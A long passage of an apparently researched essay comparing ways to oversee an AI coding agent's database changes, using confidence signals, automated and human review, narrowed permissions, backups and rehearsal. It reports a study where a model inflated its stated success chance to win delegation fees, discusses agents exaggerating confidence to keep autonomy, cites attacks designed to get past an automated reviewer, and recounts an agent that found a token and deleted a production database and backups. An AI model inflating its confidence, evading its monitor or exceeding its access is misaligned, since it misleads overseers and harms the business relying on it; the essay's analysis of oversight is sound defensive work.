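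On the main set of web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to the result, and it became more informative over the five tool calls after the switch. Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse predictions, so Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis separately for easy, medium and hard questions and found the same pattern in each group.

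One objection is that Li and colleagues' main instructions had the model estimate how likely the next tool call was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. They therefore tested one model on two sets of questions, using two other versions of the instructions that were about the final answer. Confidence still predicted correctness poorly early on and much better at the end.

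The result is less discouraging for agents that change files or systems. On a set of command-line tasks, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Those agents switched paths less often, perhaps because the lasting effects of their earlier commands made it harder to start again.

### Confidence before an irreversible step

For research questions, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar amount of work. This is sensible when the agent has only read web pages, but by the end of the checkout job, the agent has already changed the live database and emailed the customers.

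The shop could instead make the agent finish a draft before giving it permission to act. The agent would write the index command, run it on a copy of the database, and only then report its confidence. By then it should have settled on an approach, which is when confidence became informative in the research tasks. The shop could handle the customer notice the same way, asking for the agent's confidence in the finished text before giving it access to the mailing system.

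The evidence that this would work is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also judged finished drafts, and their AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58 when they weren't told to look for bugs. One possible reason for the difference is that a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question, while those reviewers could read a patch but not run it. In Li and colleagues' command-line tasks, where agents could see the effects of their own commands, the AUROC at the end was 0.79 to 0.87. This is some reason to ask for confidence after a trial run rather than after the agent reads the code.

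The wording of the question also matters. An agent may doubt that the checkout job will succeed because the notice is hard to write, even though its database command is right. The shop needs to know whether this command will build the index without blocking orders. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be wrong in different directions, so a single correction can't fix both. Kaddour and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compared confidence with the success of the whole task, not with whether an individual step was right.

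### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, also uses the eventual outcome as the training target, because many different actions can lead to success in a long task and it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. The agent reports a confidence c with every action, and training scores each report against the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where (c − Y)² is the Brier score.

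This reward is highest on average when the agent reports its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 90% gives 0.43. The outcomes come from the agent's six attempts at each training task, so nobody has to label individual actions.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text games that simulate household chores. Before training, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 across all actions, but a rule that ignored the agent and gave later actions lower scores reached 0.82. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so a late action probably belongs to a failure. To remove this effect, Hathidara looked at only the first three actions, where the position rule is no better than chance.

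Differences in task difficulty can also inflate the score, because an agent's confidence may reflect how easy the task is rather than how the current attempt is going. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and in one test compared them only at the same point in the attempt.

With depth controlled, training raised AUROC over the first three actions from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara then tested selective execution, in which the agent proceeds only when its confidence is high. Among the 10% of early actions with the highest confidence, training raised the share that belonged to successful attempts from 49% to between 56% and 66%. About 20% of all attempts succeeded. A version trained only to report confidence in the right format showed no such improvement. Training for confidence did not make the agent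 worse at the games.

With difficulty also controlled, the trained agent was no better than before training at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task. In a second game, it did improve on this measure over the first few actions, but Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward was the cause. Selecting the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence also gave no higher success rate than before training.

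Such training might teach the shop's agent to recognise an unfamiliar kind of database change as risky even without past results for it, which would be an advantage over a table. But if the agent usually gets an index command right and has made an unusual mistake this time, its confidence might not fall. A person or a second model would still have to find the mistake by checking the command itself.

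Some failures come from missing information rather than a lack of skill. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary details from coding and database tasks, or made them ambiguous or contradictory, and gave agents a tool for asking a person. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved only 4–24% if they had to decide when to ask. Rewarding a mid-sized model for asking well during training improved its judgment, so this weakness may not last.

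### If low confidence costs the agent autonomy

An agent that keeps its autonomy only by reporting high confidence may have an incentive to exaggerate. A developer could create this incentive unintentionally by rewarding agents for finishing jobs without interruptions, because that also rewards reports that avoid interruptions. Hathidara's reward discourages exaggeration by penalising confidence that the outcome doesn't justify.

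*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested a simple form of this incentive. A model earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, which was either 85% or 15%, and it chose which of the two figures to report. When the true chance was 15%, it reported 85% in 56% of cases. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this, because the model had the correct figure.

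The experiment used one model, gpt-oss-120b, whose instructions described it as "strategic" and told it to maximise its payoff. It therefore shows that a model can inflate its confidence when told to pursue a reward that depends on that confidence. It doesn't show whether agents in ordinary use do so to keep their autonomy.

In a second test, the model answered mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. When the fee was at stake, its overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, and the gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell by half, from 0.29 to 0.14. An owner can correct for uniform overconfidence by raising the threshold, but a higher threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones once both get similar confidence.

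Arghal and colleagues also prove that fully honest reporting is not a stable outcome in a two-round version of their game. If the user believes the agent is honest, a failure after a confident report looks like bad luck and does not damage trust, so the agent can exaggerate without penalty. The user also learns nothing about tasks the agent doesn't attempt. A shop that relied on confidence would have a similar gap in its records, since it would never learn whether the steps the agent handed over would have failed. It could fill part of this gap by having the agent draft those steps anyway and grading the drafts, and by checking a random sample of the steps the agent was confident about.

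### How far confidence can decide escalation

A company that uses an agent's confidence to decide when it asks for help should set the threshold itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how likely they were to be right on each decision, then let them choose to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that likelihood was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time at 91%. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often an agent asks for help, even if both were equally accurate.

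Instructions can reduce this problem. When GPT-5-mini was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and had more time to reason, it chose correctly 87% of the time, up from 65%. Further training made Qwen3.5-9B's choices almost perfect, but only when it was given the accuracy figure from records of past decisions. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training taught it to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own reliability.

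Even a fixed threshold may give inconsistent results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer could change the score enough to reverse a decision. It recommends using confidence to trigger outside verification, not as evidence that an answer is true.

The drawbacks of relying on confidence depend on the step. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, treating final confidence below 90% as a warning caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct. Since 62% of runs failed, this implies a false warning on about 17% of successful runs. Suppose the shop's agent did equally well on database changes, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. It would ask before about 23% of them (0.10 × 0.76 + 0.90 × 0.17).

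As before, an engineer who reviews every change and catches 75% of errors prevents $3,750 of expected loss per change. If the engineer reviewed only the changes the agent asked about, the loss prevented would fall to 0.76 × $3,750 = $2,850. The shop would save about $15 of the engineer's time per change, but its expected loss per change would rise by $900.

For patches, which the agent gets wrong 20% of the time, the same signal would be a reasonable substitute for reviewing everything. The engineer would review only 29% of the patches, preventing $57 of loss per patch for about $6 of the engineer's time, whereas reviewing all of them would prevent $75 for $20. The estimate for the signal is probably optimistic, because Kaddour and colleagues found much weaker discrimination on finished patches, but an undetected error in a patch costs only $500.

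*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule that reflects this difference. The agent asks a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit, so it asks before an irreversible action even when its confidence is high. *CASEL* (2026) similarly weights the risk of each tool call by its consequences instead of relying on uncertainty alone.

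Under such a rule, the shop's engineer would see a patch only when the agent's confidence was low, but would see every database command and customer notice. The engineer could still spend longer on the commands and notices in which the agent had low confidence.

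## One job under each permission scheme

The online shop can compare the schemes by running the checkout job through each of them with the illustrative reliabilities and losses from the review formula. Mistakes in reading logs again count as free. If nobody checks anything, the expected losses from the patch, the test run, the database change and the customer notice add up to

0.20 × $500 + 0.02 × $50 + 0.10 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $5,201

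The database change accounts for $5,000 of this, so the schemes differ mainly in what they do about that one step.

### Expected loss under each scheme

In the table, a careful review means an engineer studies one action, at a cost of about $20, and catches 90% of mistakes. That catch rate is an assumption and is probably too high, since the best rate Hossain and colleagues measured was 76%.

| Scheme | Expected loss | Human reviews | Steps the agent cannot do |
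|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $5,201 | 0 | None |
| Role that covers all five steps | $5,201 | 0 | None |
| Role without production access | $701 | 0 | Database change |
| Perfect task scoping | $5,201 | 0 | None |
| Approval prompts, 13.6% catch rate | $4,494 | 60 | None |
| Automated reviewer, 89% catch rate | $572 | 0 | None |
| Agent asks for a careful review when its confidence is low | $1,644 | About 1 | None |
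| Careful review of the database change only | $701 | 1 | None |
| Careful review wherever measured reliability justifies it | $521 | 3 | None |

Neither a role that covers all five steps nor perfect task scoping changes the loss, because the agent would make these mistakes using permissions the job needs. Scoping prevents harm from access the job doesn't need, but this sum doesn't include that harm. If one job in 1,000 ended like the PocketOS deletion and cost $500,000, scoping that made such a deletion impossible would save an average of $500 per job.

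A role without production access cuts the loss to $701, but an engineer must then make the database change. At the earlier figures, the engineer's mistakes still cost $500 on average, plus $200 of time. Reviewing the agent's command leads to the same loss and costs only about $23, including false alarms. Review becomes the better choice once the engineer catches more than about 86% of mistakes, rather than the 75% assumed earlier.

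The 60 approval prompts reduce the loss by only $707. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the index and the notice come last, when the engineer may catch fewer mistakes. If the engineer caught 5% of mistakes at those two steps, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands late in a session, the loss would be $4,932.

For the agent that asks when its confidence is low, the table uses the warning rates from Li and colleagues' research tasks. The engineer catches 90% of the mistakes the agent warned about, or 68% of all mistakes. This scheme takes about one review per job, the same as reviewing every database change, but the remaining loss is more than twice as large because the agent spreads its requests over all five steps, while almost all the money is at risk in one.

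Applying the review formula to each step gives the lowest loss in the table. The engineer reviews the patch, the database change and the notice, and skips the logs and tests. Reviewing the patch and the notice as well as the database change costs about $45 more and prevents $180 of loss. The shop can start this way before it has a long record of the agent's work, because it can treat an unproven agent as unreliable at every step where a mistake would be expensive. It will need that record later to justify dropping a review.

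### If the mistakes look ordinary

The $572 figure for the automated reviewer assumes a catch rate that Anthropic measured on clearly dangerous commands. Such reviewers also do well against deliberate attacks. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it. But ordinary mistakes don't look like attacks, so a reviewer may catch fewer of them.

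The closest measurements for ordinary mistakes come from code review, and they vary widely. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' comments with the problems human reviewers had raised about the same code changes. The models found 15–31% of those problems when they saw only the changed lines and a summary, and did worse when they also saw surrounding code. If the shop's reviewer caught 20% of mistakes, the expected loss would be $4,161, not much lower than with approval prompts.

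*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The best agents found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by whether its comments seemed sensible would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches. The paper recommends testing a reviewer on known defects before relying on it.

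*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from a test of reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. At a detection rate of 71.9%, the shop would lose $1,461.

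These reviewers could search the whole codebase and run programs, while Kumar's models worked from a fixed extract. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models, and models newer than Opus 5 may do better still. A catch rate of 20% is therefore too pessimistic for patches if the shop uses a good reviewer, but it could still be realistic for the index. Yang, He and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. Whether an index command will block orders depends on the size of the live table, which the command doesn't show.

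To match one careful review of the database change, the automated reviewer would have to catch mistakes that account for 86.5% of the expected loss across the whole job. If it catches 89% of mistakes that look dangerous and 20% of those that look ordinary, it would reach that level only if at least 96% of the expected loss came from mistakes that look dangerous.

The sum also assumes that someone fixes every mistake the reviewer catches, but a reviewer's comment prevents a loss only if the agent then makes the right correction. In a small experiment in *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), one company's model wrote a patch, another company's model reviewed it, and the first model revised it. Of 40 completed runs, 36 failed hidden tests before the review, and all 36 still failed afterwards. The design made success unlikely, because the reviewer had one turn and no tools, and the models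 received only a title for nine of the 12 problems.

An agent may also change correct code in response to comments. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave two coding models GitHub Copilot's comments on defect-free changes, and each model edited the code unnecessarily in 12 of 15 runs. Such an edit could introduce a new fault into a working patch, whereas a false alarm about a command usually causes only one retry.

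### If the agent is better or worse at the database change

The next table keeps the other four steps the same and varies the agent's reliability at the database change.

| Scheme | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $20,201 | $5,201 | $701 | $251 |
| Approval prompts, 13.6% catch rate | $17,454 | $4,494 | $606 | $217 |
| Automated reviewer, 20% catch rate | $16,161 | $4,161 | $561 | $201 |
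| Agent asks when its confidence is low | $6,384 | $1,644 | $222 | $79 |
| Careful review of the database change only | $2,201 | $701 | $251 | $206 |
| Automated reviewer, 89% catch rate | $2,222 | $572 | $77 | $28 |

If the automated reviewer really catches 89% of mistakes, it does better than the engineer's careful review of the database change, as long as the agent gets at least about 64% of those changes right. Below that, the engineer's slightly higher catch rate on the database step outweighs the automated reviewer's checks on the other steps.

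If the automated reviewer catches only 20%, the careful review is better until the agent is about 99.9% reliable. Between those two extremes, which scheme is better depends on how well the automated reviewer catches ordinary mistakes. The shop can measure that in an afternoon by giving the reviewer some old mistakes. The agent would have to make its weekly database change without an error for almost six years to show with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable at that job.

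Once reliability reaches 98.7%, asking when confidence is low works better than the careful review. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the patch and the notice, and the review covers only the database change. The review is still worth its cost at 99.9% reliability, where it prevents $45 of loss for about $23.

If the engineer reviews only the database change and catches 75% of faulty ones, the remaining loss is $1,451. The engineer would need to catch about 93% of faulty database changes to beat an automated reviewer that catches 89% of mistakes, but only about 21% to beat one that catches 20%.

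### Making a mistake cheaper

The shop can also change the job so that a mistake costs less than the $50,000 assumed under all these schemes. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will not trust agents with important work while a catastrophe remains plausible, however good the agents are on average. It calls for systems around an agent that limit the consequences of failure, for example by isolating its work and making changes reversible.

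The cheapest way to do this is to let the agent do nothing to the live database except add an index, which limits the loss from a mistake there to $2,000. The expected loss for the whole job falls from $5,201 to $401, which is lower than any figure in the first table, even though the agent is no more reliable and nobody reviews anything.

A tested backup helps when the agent needs wider access. Suppose the shop can restore its orders quickly enough to cut the average loss from $50,000 to $5,000. The expected loss for the job falls to $701, the same as if an engineer caught 90% of the mistakes, but nobody has to spot a mistake before it happens. The shop has to practise restoring the data, or it won't know whether the backup works or how long recovery takes.

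The backup must also be somewhere the agent can't reach. In the PocketOS deletion, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway, the hosting provider, also kept disaster backups at another site. Despite the recovery, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

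A rehearsal lets the agent make its mistake on a copy, where it does almost no harm. *Database Testing* (abrandl, 2021), a design document from the software company GitLab, reports that the company's staging database was less than 5% of the size of the live one, and that changes that worked in staging often failed in production. The document proposes running each change on a full copy of the live database, which GitLab could create in seconds because the copy shares unchanged data with the original. The test reports how long the change took and whether it held any locks that would block other users. The checkout agent's index command could cause such a lock.

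According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, developers now can't merge a database change until this test succeeds. The main drawback is that the copy contains real customer data and has to be protected. GitLab cuts the test environment off from the outside network and lets only database maintainers read the full output. It considered removing sensitive data instead, but that would have been error-prone and changed the data enough to make the timings less realistic.

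Agents already use copies heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches, or working copies, as people did, and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

If the agent can correct its work after a failed rehearsal, the command it finally runs on the live database is also more likely to be right. *ROSTrans* (2026) measured this kind of improvement on a different task, converting robot software to a newer system. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12 of 108 tasks on the first attempt and 53 after three rounds of seeing what happened when its code ran. If a rehearsal exposed half of the agent's database mistakes and the agent corrected them, the expected loss from the shop's job would fall from $5,201 to $2,701, assuming the original $50,000 loss. A rehearsal wouldn't reveal a plan to run the command at the busiest hour of the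 day.

### Combining the schemes

The shop can combine schemes. Del Rosario and colleagues combine a role ceiling with tools limited to the current step, and would also require a person's approval before the agent writes to a production database or sends an important email. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they suggest temporary access, with human approval where appropriate. They add that some tasks are so small and safe that checking them takes more effort than it saves, which is true of the shop's log searches and test runs.

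The table adds these layers to the checkout job one at a time. It uses the pessimistic 20% catch rate for the automated reviewer.

| Layer added | Expected loss afterwards | What the layer costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,201 | Nothing |
| Role ceiling, with task scope inside it | $5,201 | Setting up permissions, and delays when the agent lacks one it needs |
| Live database permission limited to adding an index | $401 | Writing the rule, and a separate request for any other database work |
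| Rehearsal that exposes half of the database mistakes | $301 | Running and protecting the copy |
| Automated review of most actions | $241 | A few dollars per job, and occasional wrong blocks |
| Careful human review of the database command and the notice | $97 | About $46 of an engineer's time |

The role and task scope don't change this sum, but the narrower database permission would be of little use without them. If the agent could find an administrator's password in another file, as the PocketOS agent found a token, it could still delete the orders table.

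Narrowing the database permission makes by far the largest difference. It cuts the database change's share of the expected loss from 96% to half, so the notice and the patch then matter more. A team that reviewed everything first and narrowed the permission later would spend money on reviews to guard against a loss it could have removed.

The two human reviews cost $46, and they are worth it only if the automated reviewer catches less than about three-quarters of mistakes. With a 20% catch rate, the human reviews prevent $144 of loss. If the automated reviewer caught 89%, they would prevent about $20, less than they cost. The shop should keep the human reviews until it has tested its automated reviewer on ordinary mistakes.

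Most of the remaining $97 comes from patches. With these numbers, a careful human review of the patch would also pay for itself, preventing $72 of loss for about $23. But a code reviewer as good as the best one Yang, He and colleagues tested would catch most faulty patches first. Human review would then prevent about $25 of loss for roughly the same $23, so the shop could reasonably skip it for small changes. Yang, He and colleagues would let agents merge code unsupervised only when the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. Pereira and colleagues think review agents should assist people rather than decide what to merge.

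Del Rosario and colleagues would also have an expert check the agent's whole plan before it acts. They warn that if a plan is plausible but wrong, approving each step only ensures that the agent carries out the wrong plan correctly. In the checkout job, an engineer could check the plan once the agent has found the slow query. This review has no value in the table because wrong diagnoses are assumed to cost nothing. At the assumed 90% catch rate, checking the diagnosis would be worth paying for if a wrong one cost more than about $2,600 in wasted work.

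The layers of review probably miss more of the same mistakes than the table allows for. The table multiplies the share of mistakes that each reviewer misses, which is correct only if a mistake that gets past one reviewer is no more likely to get past the next. In Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. People and the model together caught 82.1%, whereas independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have caught about 86%. Together they therefore missed about a quarter more bugs than independent reviewers would have, and a similar overlap would leave the shop's loss somewhat above $97.
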